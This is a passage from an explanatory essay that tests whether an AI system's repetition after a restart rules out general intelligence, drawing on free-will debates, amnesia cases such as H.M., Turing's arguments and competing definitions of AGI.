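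Springer and colleagues asked models to brainstorm first or to write several stories in one go. Both methods increased variety, the second more than the first, but the assistants' stories remained much less varied than those of their base models. Karouzos and colleagues found that when Think was made to answer without reasoning first, its answers remained about as uniform and became less accurate, which suggests that the narrowing is in the weights.

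The remaining option is to change the training. In Springer's method, each document in the main training starts with short notes on its topic, type and characters, so the model learns to produce notes as varied as the documents. The later training teaches the model to write a good answer from given notes, but doesn't change how it produces notes. The finished model samples notes and then writes from them. Models trained this way lost up to six times less variety than ordinary ones, and on the story test a model with 2.5 billion parameters recovered about 85% of the gap to its base model. This is the most promising result of the group, though 2.5 billion parameters is small by present standards, and a company would have to repeat the expensive main training to use the method. Skipping the imitation stage, as RL-Zero did to reach its 93%, is simpler, but the RL-Zero variants solved only 50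 to 61% of the arithmetic problems.

### What remains of premise 2

These systems give different outputs for different inputs, so the claim of "identical outputs" is false in its most literal sense. Schaeffer's group found a median similarity of about 0.11 between answers to different requests. A chat assistant that samples its words on a busy server also doesn't repeat itself word for word after a fresh start, but an operator can make it do so by using either a temperature of zero or a fixed seed, together with arithmetic whose results don't depend on batch size. The same applies to word-for-word agreement between copies.

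The loose reading is partly true. If the woman asks for a chickpea and spinach recipe again on Tuesday, the wording will almost certainly be new, but there is a good chance the dish will again be a curry, unless the service has added a note about Monday to the context. The critic is right that finished assistants tend to repeat one kind of answer when many would do. But this claim is much weaker than premise 2, and the tendency comes more from a late stage of training, which developers can change, than from starting afresh.

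## Whether repeating the same output rules out general intelligence

An operator who accepts slower software can make a chat assistant repeat itself word for word after every fresh start. Suppose someone does this, so that premise 2 is true of that assistant in the strictest sense. Premise 3 says that the assistant therefore lacks whatever makes human intelligence general. Whether that follows depends on why the assistant repeats itself, and a slightly wider version of F(W, C, r) helps to show this:

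behaviour = f(state, input, noise)

The state is everything inside the system when it starts. For a language model, that means the weights and any saved notes, and for a person, the brain and the rest of the body. The input is whatever then arrives from outside. Noise is anything else that affects the behaviour, such as the throw of a die. A fresh start restores the state. If the input and the noise are also the same, the system must behave the same way, however intelligent it is, because the formula contains nothing else that could change its behaviour.

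### A person restored to an earlier state

Suppose the woman who wanted a chickpea recipe were returned to her exact physical state on Monday evening, with the same kitchen around her and the same sounds from the street. She would be just as hungry and would not remember the first Monday, so she would presumably type the same question. If she did, nobody would conclude that she had never been intelligent.

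The restoration would have to be perfect, though. Turing wrote in 1950 that moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Small physical errors don't grow like this in a digital computer, because its parts switch between definite states. (The rounding differences on a busy server come from the order of the additions, not from physical errors.) Engineers can therefore restart a computer from exactly the same state, which nobody can do with a person, but this difference concerns how easily the two can be restored.

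Libertarians about free will would reject the formula itself. They hold that people sometimes choose freely, and that they couldn't if the past and the laws of nature fixed every choice. On their view, the restored woman might choose differently even though everything about her and her kitchen was the same.

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen used almost the same thought experiment against them. Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, explains his "rollback argument" with Alice, who is deciding whether to lie. Nothing in the past determines what she will do. God repeatedly returns the universe to the moment before her choice and lets events run again. Say she lies in 35 of the first 100 replays, 326 of the first 1,000 and 3,076 of the first 10,000. The proportion seems to be settling at about 30%, so she apparently had a 30% chance of lying each time. But then whether she lies is no more up to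 her than the result of tossing a biased coin.

In effect, van Inwagen treats Alice's free choice as random. Buchak replies that the proportion of lies across replays has to settle only if every replay has the same fixed probability of a lie, which is the point in dispute. Alice might lie the first time, tell the truth the next 9 times, lie the next 90, tell the truth the next 900, and so on. The proportion of lies would then keep swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11. A libertarian can therefore say that a free choice has no objective probability, and so is neither determined nor a matter of chance. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, doubts that libertarians can plausibly distinguish undetermined actions from randomized outcomes. Cogley (2015), in *Rolling Back the Luck Problem for Libertarianism*, defends libertarians by arguing that someone who would choose differently in some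 replays may still control what she does.

No experiment can decide this, since nobody can run the replays. If the libertarians are right, people differ from a repeatable machine, but a defender of premise 3 still has to show that this difference matters to intelligence. If someone asked the restored woman for 7 × 8 a hundred times, she should answer "56" every time, and any variation would count against her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* gives the example of Elena, who has strong reasons for one option and weaker reasons for another, but still has some chance of choosing the second. That chance may bear on whether she is responsible for her choice, but it doesn't make her any better at choosing.

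The philosopher Alfred Mele puts the indeterminism earlier, in which beliefs happen to come to mind while a person deliberates. That is more relevant to intelligence, because the right thought at the right moment can solve a problem. But the thought would be just as useful if a fully determined process had produced it.

### Patients who come close to a fresh start

Transient global amnesia, a sudden loss of memory that lasts 24 hours at most, is a little like restoring a person to an earlier state. According to the *Guideline “Transient Global Amnesia (TGA)” of the German Society of Neurology*, patients retain new information for only 30 to 180 seconds. They keep asking what time it is and what is going on, but they know who they are and can still drive or cook. *Forgetting the Unforgettable*, a clinical review, lists language, calculation, reasoning and abstract thinking among the abilities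 that remain intact.

Radiolab's *Loops* (2011), a radio programme, plays the sound from a video of one patient, Mary Sue Campbell, in hospital with her daughter Christine. In a loop lasting about 90 seconds, Campbell asked the date, learned that her birthday had already passed, said "darn", asked what had happened and called the whole thing creepy, then asked the date again. She had been doing this for two and a half hours, and a nurse was apparently mouthing the words along with her. Her doctor, Jonathan Vlahos, had seen about six such patients, and all of them repeated themselves like this. He said that with the same room, doctor and beeping machines, the output never varied, and the patient almost seemed to have no free will.

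The recordings are a little less uniform than that. Campbell asked about her birthday in several different wordings, much as a chat assistant gives the same answer in new words. This doesn't prove that her brain was noisy, because her state and input also changed. She had been awake for longer each time, and Christine varied the wording of her answers. When Christine told her that they had been having the same conversation for two and a half hours, Campbell replied "Get out of here", which was a sensible response to the news.

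Other patients do the same in writing. *Repetitive Questioning and Writing in a Patient with Transient Global Amnesia*, by Koo, Kim and Nam, describes a 52-year-old woman who repeatedly wrote about the date, her younger sister's marriage and her children's schooling, without grammar or spelling mistakes. She recovered after about six hours. In the diary of Clive Wearing, whose amnesia did not pass, the repetition changed with the input. Radiolab (2010) reports that he wrote at 10:06 that he was awake for the first time. A minute later, with that entry in front of him, he wrote the same thing again and added that the earlier entry should be ignored.

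Few people would say that Campbell lost her general intelligence that morning and got it back in the evening. She could still follow an explanation and be astonished by it. But her amnesia lasted only hours, and a critic might want a permanent case.

Henry Molaison, known for most of his life only as H.M., is the most famous amnesia patient. He had severe epilepsy, and in September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville tried to reduce his seizures by removing the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, report an IQ of 104 the month before the operation and 112 about 20 months after it. They suggest that he improved because he was less drowsy. He scored only 67 on a separate memory scale.

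At that later examination he gave the date as March 1953. He had just been talking to another doctor but denied that anyone had spoken to him. Ten months after his family moved house, he still hadn't learned the new address. He did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without improving, reread the same magazines as if they were new, and couldn't find a lawn mower he might have used the day before. Half an hour after lunch, he didn't remember eating. His IQ stayed about the same for the rest of his life. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* reports scores of 116 at age 44 and 112 at 71 or 72, although it argues that he also had some trouble with language.

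Scoville and Milner describe another patient, D.C., a doctor with the same memory loss and an IQ of 122, who thought he had arrived at the hospital the night before when he had been there for six weeks. A third patient with severe memory loss, M.B., had an IQ of only 78, but she also had a psychotic illness, and there is no score from before her operation. More recently, *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients* reported an average IQ of 105 for seven patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. Because all seven had problems only with memory, they show that such damage can spare other abilities, but not how often it does.

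None of these patients started completely fresh. H.M. could still learn motor skills, and he learned the layout of his house by walking through it every day, according to *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory*. He also kept what he had learned as a child, so his case is not evidence against the upbringing claim. It is evidence against premise 3, because he retained very little from one day to the next and still reasoned as well as most people. A critic can fairly answthat an IQ test consists of short problems that supply most of the information needed to solve them, so it would not measure what H.M. had lost.

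### A die and two copies

Suppose a machine answers every question with the same recipe for chickpea curry. Connecting it to a die that picks one of six stored recipes would vary its outputs from one fresh start to the next, but would not make it more intelligent. It would still answer a question about the French Revolution with a recipe. If repetition were all that kept a machine from being generally intelligent, adding a die would solve the problem. Sampling gives a language model the same kind of variety, though the model has much better answers to choose from.

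Randomness can be useful, and Turing recommended it for machines that learn. His example was a search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can start at 51 and go up, or try numbers at random, which avoids keeping track of those already tried. Going up reaches the only answer, 81, on the 31st try, while random guesses would need about 150 tries on average. Turing was thinking of problems with many solutions, where an orderly search may first have to get through a long stretch without any. But even there, the choices don't have to be truly random. He noted that a machine could base them on the digits of π, and that an observer normally couldn't tell the difference. That machine would search about as well as one that made truly random choices, and it would repeat itself exactly after every restart.

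Repeatable machines can also learn different things. Consider two copies of the Laplace predictor, which revises its estimate of the chance of heads after every coin flip. Both copies start at 1/2. One then gets 90 heads and 10 tails, and the other gets 10 heads and 90 tails. The first copy's estimate is now (90 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 89%, and the second's is (10 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 11%. The calculation involves no noise, so if someone resets both copies and swaps their flips, the estimates swap as well.

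The predictor is much too simple to be intelligent, but the same holds for systems that learn a great deal. If DeepMind had run AlphaGo Zero's training twice with the same seeds and the same order of arithmetic, it would have got the same champion twice, and the second would have played just as well as the first. (AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal general agent, is repeatable too.)

A defender of the restart argument may object that the reset erases whatever the two predictors learned, but restoring the woman also erases everything she learned since Monday. A reset deletes learning by definition, so a system's behaviour afterwards can't show whether it would have kept learning without the reset.

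### Turing's replies to two older objections

The restart argument resembles Ada Lovelace's 1843 objection that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage planned but never completed, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence that a machine could learn, but that this didn't make it impossible. He added that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed and a suitable program, it could have imitated any digital machine that did learn.

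Some people put the objection differently and said that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work wasn't just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. Others said that a machine can never surprise anyone. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, because a person who knows a set of facts doesn't immediately see all their consequences. He had a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another one, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number. The program presumably gave the same reply whenever it got the same number, so a machine can be repeatable and still be unpredictable. (It wasn't intelligent for that reason, of course. A good cipher is unpredictable too.)

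A result can also be original even if the program keeps repeating it. Suppose a program finds a proof that no mathematician knew, and finds the same proof again after every restart. Mathematicians learn something new only from the first run, but the later runs don't make the first any less original. Lovelace's objection is about whether the program could find such a proof at all, which the restart argument doesn't address.

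The argument from informality of behaviour starts from the fact that no set of rules tells a person what to do in every situation. A driver stops at a red light and goes at a green one, but a faulty traffic light may show both. Some people concluded that humans can't be machines, since machines follow complete rules. Turing thought they had confused rules of conduct, which people can know and follow, with laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as they apply to a body, such as that a man squeaks if someone pinches him. People may have no complete rules of conduct and still obey complete laws of behaviour, in which case f exists for a person too, even if nobody could ever write it down.

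Turing used a similar distinction to explain how a machine with fixed rules can learn. Its basic rules never change and determine how it will react whatever its history. Learning changes only less fundamental rules, which may be temporary. In the formula, f stays the same and the state changes, as in the two Laplace predictors.

### The argument without the repetition

Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including "learn from experience" and "have as much diversity of behaviour as a man". He thought the complaint about diversity just meant that machines had too little storage. The restart argument equates a lack of variety with a failure to learn, but a better version would address learning directly.

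One could test for it by starting two copies of a system in the same state and giving them different experiences. The tester then removes every trace of those experiences from the input, asks both copies the same question with the same noise, and compares

f(state after experience 1, question, noise) with f(state after experience 2, question, noise)

If the answers match on every question, the experiences have left nothing behind. If they differ, something has remained, although it needn't be learning, since a damaged memory chip would also make a difference. The experience should have made the system better at something, and the improvement should last. The argument then becomes:

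1. General intelligence requires that experience lastingly improve what a system can do.
2. Nothing that happens to this machine after its training lastingly improves what it can do.
3. This machine is therefore not generally intelligent.

The new step 2 replaces premise 2 of the original argument, that the machine repeats itself after a restart. Step 1 adds the unstated assumption that premise 3 depended on. The revised argument requires experience to have an effect but not to be varied, so it no longer relies on premise 1.

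| System | Repeats itself after a restart | Experience lastingly improves it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe machine with a die | No | No |
| Chat assistant that samples, with fixed weights and no notes | Rarely | No |
| The same assistant with a fixed seed and fixed arithmetic | Yes | No |
| Laplace predictor | Yes | Yes |

An operator who deletes everything after each chat can make any machine fail the test, just as a surgeon could make a person fail it. Step 2 should therefore be about what the machine could retain if its operator let it. Whether present systems could retain enough is an empirical question.

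H.M. is a problem for step 1. He learned few new facts after 1953, yet most people would hesitate to say that he was no longer generally intelligent. A defender of step 1 could point to the motor skills he did learn, but those seem a poor basis for calling him generally intelligent. The defender could also say that he kept the general intelligence he had built up before the operation, but then a machine with fixed weights might likewise keep general intelligence that it built up during training.

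A better answer is that H.M. had lost part of his general intelligence, and the IQ test didn't measure the loss. He could reason about a problem in front of him, but he would have had great difficulty learning a new profession or running a project that took months. On this view, lasting learning is a matter of degree, and how much of it AGI needs would depend on how long its tasks take and how much it can keep in its context during them.

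## What the main definitions of general intelligence imply

Whether a machine has to keep learning to count as generally intelligent depends on the definition, and researchers have never agreed on one, not even those who picked the name. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes how a group of researchers in 2001 wanted a title for a book about machines with general abilities. By then, people used "artificial intelligence" for anything from chess programs to spam filters. Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree, proposed "artificial general intelligence". (The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, but hardly anyone noticed.) Pei Wang, who took part in the same discussion, defines intelligence so differently from Legg that the best possible agent by Legg's definition isn't intelligent at all by Wang's.

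### Reward across all environments

Legg and Marcus Hutter set out their definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They measure an agent's intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π

Here π is the rule the agent uses to choose each action from everything that has happened to it so far. An environment μ takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. V_μ^π is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces the environment, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) is larger for simpler environments. The sum Σ runs over all environments that a computer program could produce, and the result Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.

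Suppose only two environments existed, whose shortest programs are 2 and 4 bits long, which gives them weights of 1/4 and 1/16. An agent that expects a reward of 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.4 in the other scores 0.8/4 + 0.4/16 = 0.225. If the two rewards were swapped, it would score 0.15.

The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, which Hutter had described some years earlier. At every step, AIXI considers all the programs that could have produced what it has seen so far, gives the shorter ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward from then on. No computer can run it, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and some of them never finish.

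By this definition, no agent is more intelligent than AIXI, which makes no random choices and so would repeat itself after every reset. The formula also starts the agent afresh in each environment, since each V_μ^π begins with the agent's first action there and nothing carries over from any other environment. Randomness can't raise the highest possible score. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between two fixed ways of acting, its expected reward is the average of theirs, which is never more than the better of the two.

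Learning within an environment matters, because the agent chooses each action based on its whole history. A language model with fixed weights can do this as long as the history fits into its context. When the history grows longer than that, the model loses part of it and does worse than a system that had learned from the lost events. So the model has some universal intelligence, but less than it would have with a lasting memory.

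Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that a computer can only approach the value of Υ, which makes it difficult to build a test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program is 100 bits longer than another's counts about 10³⁰ times less, so a complex task such as running a school would hardly affect the score.

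### Learning from little, and adapting with little

François Chollet returned to the subject in 2019, two years after his essay on the intelligence explosion, and defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". A program that needs millions of practice games to become good at chess has a lot of skill but may have little intelligence. If we leave out how Chollet weights the tasks and averages over possible courses of training, his formula is roughly

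intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalizing) / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knew about the task beforehand, and experience is what it got from practice. Generalizing is harder when the test differs more from the practice. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a card game and both start with 10 units of prior knowledge. One needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 90, for totals of 20 and 100, so the first is five times as intelligent at that task.

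This formula doesn't penalize repetition. A student who learns the game from ten hands, and after a reset learns it again from the same ten hands, is equally efficient both times. Having fixed weights doesn't necessarily rule a system out either, since it can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from its context and then play well, even if it has lost the skill by the next day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar test, which counts how many actions a system needs in an unfamiliar environment. People disagree about how to count the training. If everything a language model learned from its training text counts as priors, the denominator is enormous, and the model must show great skill on very unfamiliar tasks to get a decent score.

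Wang, who built a reasoning system called NARS, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Under this definition, an intelligent system has limited computing power, has to respond in real time, and must accept tasks nobody foresaw. An emergency room doctor works like this. She doesn't know what is wrong with the patient and has ten minutes to decide, and the outcome affects how she treats the next patient. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so Wang's definition excludes it.

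Wang's definition also excludes a model with fixed weights, except perhaps during a single run, because nothing that happens to the model changes how it handles later tasks. His definition therefore comes closest to supporting the restart argument. A system that adapted as he requires would often answer the same question differently a month later, because it would have learned something in between. But even this system would repeat itself if an engineer restored its earlier state.

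### Definitions that start from human abilities

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists explain this with a general factor called g. In the simplest model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their correlations with g. If vocabulary correlates with g at 0.8 and pattern puzzles at 0.7, they correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. *M3GIA* (2024) describes the most widely accepted version of this theory, Cattell-Horn-Carroll, which places g above 16 broad abilities, such as short-term memory, and more than 80 narrow ones.

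Since g comes from differences between individuals, it can't apply to a thousand copies of one model. They would all get the same scores apart from random variation, so there would be no correlations to explain. A researcher could instead test many different models and extract a common factor from their scores, but that factor might reflect little more than how much each company spent on training.

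Google DeepMind's "levels of AGI", which Meredith Morris and colleagues proposed in a 2023 paper, compare a system with skilled people on a wide range of non-physical tasks. According to Benjamin Todd in *Do we already have AGI?*, "competent AGI" has to beat the 50th percentile of these people, "expert AGI" the 90th, and a superintelligent system everyone. To count as competent, a translation program would therefore have to beat the median translator, which is much harder than beating the median adult. The 2025 update of the paper still put AI at the "emerging" level, below "competent". Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, so its upbringing and repetitiveness don't matter. But the tasks include learning new skills, and they don't specify how long the system has to keep them.

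*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is stricter about memory. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI on ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, each worth up to 10 points, and leaves out physical abilities such as touch and movement.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
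|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

To score on long-term memory storage, a system might have to name a person it met yesterday, summarize the ending of a novel draft from the day before, or format a balance sheet to a standard that came up earlier in the week. Linking unrelated things is worth 4 points, remembering stories and events 3, and exact recall 3. GPT-5 got none of these 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a very long context as a way to hide the deficit, because it is expensive and doesn't work for tasks that take days or weeks.

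GPT-5 is an old model by now, but no newer official scores seem to exist. In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues run for the definition still listed only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) also uses the published scores. The latest systems would very likely do better on reasoning and vision. For memory, *DyadMem* (2026) tested 20 models on what they remembered from working with users. When given the right memories, the models answered 79% to 96% of the questions correctly. When they had to store and find the memories themselves, the average fell to 48% for open-weight models and 57% for proprietary ones. This test differs from the one used for the definition, but the results suggest that memory is no longer at zero and is still a weak point.

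Adding up the points can mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes not letting strong abilities fully make up for weak ones. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as fractions of their maximum, a family of averages does this:

average = ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

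With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. With p = 1/2 it scores 49%, and as p approaches 0 the average falls to zero, because one of the ten scores is zero. Choosing a lower p means treating each ability as more necessary to a general mind.

### Four cases

The table applies the definitions to a model that repeats itself exactly, the same model with moderate random sampling, a model that keeps learning, and a person who can't form new memories.

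| Definition | Repeatable model, fixed weights | Same model with sampling | Model that keeps learning | Person without new memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Some, but loses reward when the history outgrows its context | No more than the best repeatable version | More in long environments | More in short environments than in long ones |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Some, for skills it learns within a run | About the same | More, if it learns from little | Some, for what they learn within minutes and for motor skills |
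| Adaptation with insufficient resources | No, except perhaps within a run | The same | Yes, if it also copes with limited time and unforeseen tasks | Very little |
| General factor g | No score without other, different systems | The same | The same | Often a normal score |
| Levels of AGI | Possible, if learning within a run is enough | The same | Possible | Competent at short tasks, not at those that take weeks |
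| Ten abilities | At most 90% | At most 90% | Up to 100% | At most about 90% |

Sampling doesn't change any answer in the table from no to yes. Lasting learning matters under most of the definitions, but how much varies widely. A model without it loses 10 points under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, while Wang's definition depends almost entirely on it.

The last column is a useful check on a definition because H.M. still reasoned well. A definition under which he was barely intelligent seems too strict about learning. Wang could answer that H.M. adapted from minute to minute, but then a language model that adapts within a long run also deserves some credit. The ten-ability score gives a more plausible result for H.M. He would lose the points for memory storage and probably some for general knowledge, since one sample question is who the president of the United States is. A model that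 stopped learning when its training ended would get the same question wrong once a new president took office.

### Whether anything is generally intelligent

In a 2017 essay, Chollet used the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that general intelligence does not exist. According to the theorem, all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, three coin flips can produce eight sequences. Two of these begin with two heads, and one ends in heads and the other in tails. If all eight sequences are equally likely, no rule for guessing the third flip after two heads is better than any other.

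In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky argued that this hardly matters in a world with regularities. If every sequence were equally likely, even a thousand heads in a row would be no reason to expect another. The Laplace predictor, which adjusts its estimate after every flip, gives a sequence with M heads and N tails a probability of

M! × N! / (M + N + 1)!

where M! means 1 × 2 × … × M. A predictor that always puts the chance of heads at 50% gives every sequence of 100 flips the same probability, 1/2¹⁰⁰. If 50 of the flips are heads, the Laplace predictor gives the actual sequence about an eighth of that. But if only 7 are heads, it gives the actual sequence about 8 × 10¹⁷ times as much. Averaged over all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, the two predictors come out exactly level, as the theorem requires. But a coin that lands heads 7% of the time is an ordinary thing to meet in the real world, and the Laplace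 predictor pays very little for being ready for it.

Yudkowsky uses this to put predictors in order. A rule that always predicts 73% works for one kind of coin, and the Laplace predictor works for any coin with a fixed bias. Given the sequence HTTHTTHTT, the Laplace predictor would settle on a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon sees the pattern and predicts each flip. He ranks people below Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable method that learns any pattern a short program can generate. One of these predictors can still be more general than another despite the theorem, in the sense of doing well in more of the environments our world is likely to contain. This is a good answer to the theorem, but it doesn't measure how far up the order people are or how far a machine could get.

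*More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, a 2022 exchange published by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, includes the psychologist Steven Pinker's reply to the writer Sarah Constantin, who had asked why g couldn't extend beyond the human range. Pinker accepts g as a measure of differences between people, but he compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with better engines tend to have better sound systems too, but the rating doesn't explain how an engine works, and nobody could build a supercar by imagining a higher rating. He added that if superintelligence meant sky-high IQ scores, it had existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person. He compared "superintelligence" to "superpower", a word that anyone can define but that doesn't correspond to a single thing in the world.

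Aaronson answered that people can recognize many things that nobody knows how to build. He said a 19th-century sceptic could have asked whether it made sense to imagine one device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult sums, as if a single "superpower" would enable all of them. The general-purpose computer turned out to be that device. Pinker pointed to the difficulty of getting a machine to drive, which is a single and fairly simple goal, and told Aaronson to multiply that difficulty by all the other tasks people do. Aaronson agreed that this would have been sound advice for people starting a century of work on computers, but said it would not have proved their idea incoherent.

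Pinker is right that human IQ scores don't extend meaningfully to machines, and the copies with no g are one reason. But AGI doesn't have to mean a high g. A single computer can keep calendars and play music whether or not those abilities are correlated, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about how long it will take to add other abilities. So Pinker's doubt is a better argument for a long timeline than against the concept.

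Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, denies that even humans are generally intelligent. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected in 2025 that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general" because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk took Hassabis's side. Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) reply in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people never have enough time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They think people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human chess player ever. A chess program that isn't difficult to write plays far better than he does, so they consider him good at chess only by human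 standards.

Carlsen's defeat shows that humans are far from the best at chess, not that they are narrow. A decathlete who would lose each of the ten events to a specialist can still do all ten. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a finite amount of energy, divided among infinitely many tasks, leaves nothing for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but the Laplace predictor handles every bias of a coin with one rule. Their claim that a specialist can usually beat a generalist at the specialist's own task is more convincing. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the predictor that assumed this from the start does better than the Laplace predictor on the early flips.

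Much of this dispute is about what "general" means. If it means able to learn everything, LeCun is right, but the term is then useless for people as well as machines. Most people do qualify if it means able to learn a very wide range of things under real limits, and Hassabis then doesn't need to appeal to unlimited time and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do and also do useful things that people can't. Their definition has the advantage of focusing on the speed of learning. They criticize OpenAI's definition because nobody could assess whether a system meets it when the list of tasks keeps growing, but "anything important" seems no easier to assess.

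### Abilities too uneven for one scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel accept that general intelligence exists but reject any single scale for it. They consider a mind more general when it can use information to reach more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments. They argue that because there are countless goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, for any formula that gives an overall score, another equally plausible one will give a very different result. They expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside surprising failures.

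Hendrycks's scores illustrate Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point. If memory storage counted for nothing and the other nine abilities counted equally, GPT-5 would score 63%. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total, it would score 44%. Neither weighting is obviously wrong. Yet GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it comes out ahead whatever the weights. The argument therefore rules out a precise overall score but still allows some comparisons, though GPT-5 and H.M. would be much harder to rank.

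They also warn critics against relying on bizarre mistakes. Changes to a picture too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. That shows a blind spot, as optical illusions do in people, and nobody takes those illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, enthusiasts can't infer general intelligence from an IQ test, since a machine could score high without the abilities that accompany a high score in a person. For premise 3, this means exact repetition would at most be another oddity, unless a critic can name goals that a repetitive system can't achieve.

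### The claim that AGI already exists

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues conclude that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They assume that humans have general intelligence, and they set the opposite view aside as too remote from most discussion of AI (*Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, 2026, a set of notes on the comment).

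Chen and colleagues judge machines by increasingly demanding kinds of evidence. Erika Johnson's summary for the university lists three levels. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think that language models have reached the first two levels, and they don't require the third for general intelligence, because almost no human would reach it.

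Comparing machines with ordinary people is fair. But a model can produce nearly all of the evidence at the first two levels within a single run, without remembering anything the next day, so the conclusion depends on a definition of AGI that doesn't require lasting learning. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, the same model would score at most 90%. They and Chen's group could agree on everything the model can do but disagree on whether it is AGI.

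*Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), a letter to Nature in reply, objects that tests of behaviour may reward pattern matching. This is a serious worry if the model saw similar problems in training, and testers can check for this by rewording problems and writing new ones. If the model solves those too, "pattern matching" only describes how it solves them, and critics need to identify tasks the method can't do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that good results on many benchmarks aren't enough. He cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That forecast is from 2025, and firms can be slow to adopt a technology that works, so it is weak evidence about what the systems can do. Marcus also argues that systems which score well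 on idealized tests can reliably do only a small part of most jobs, which is more relevant to whether they are general.

The claim came back in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time and "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists. It checks Astra against many of the tests that researchers have proposed and finds strong results on some, but nobody had tried Astra on others.

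AGI Society also distinguishes the abilities of a single system from the combined abilities of several. Within days of these statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra helped to formalize and verify the proof, but a different, unreleased model had produced it. If one system finds proofs, another drives cars and a third predicts how proteins fold, their combined abilities may be very broad without any of them being a general intelligence.

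### Moving the goalposts and lowering the bar

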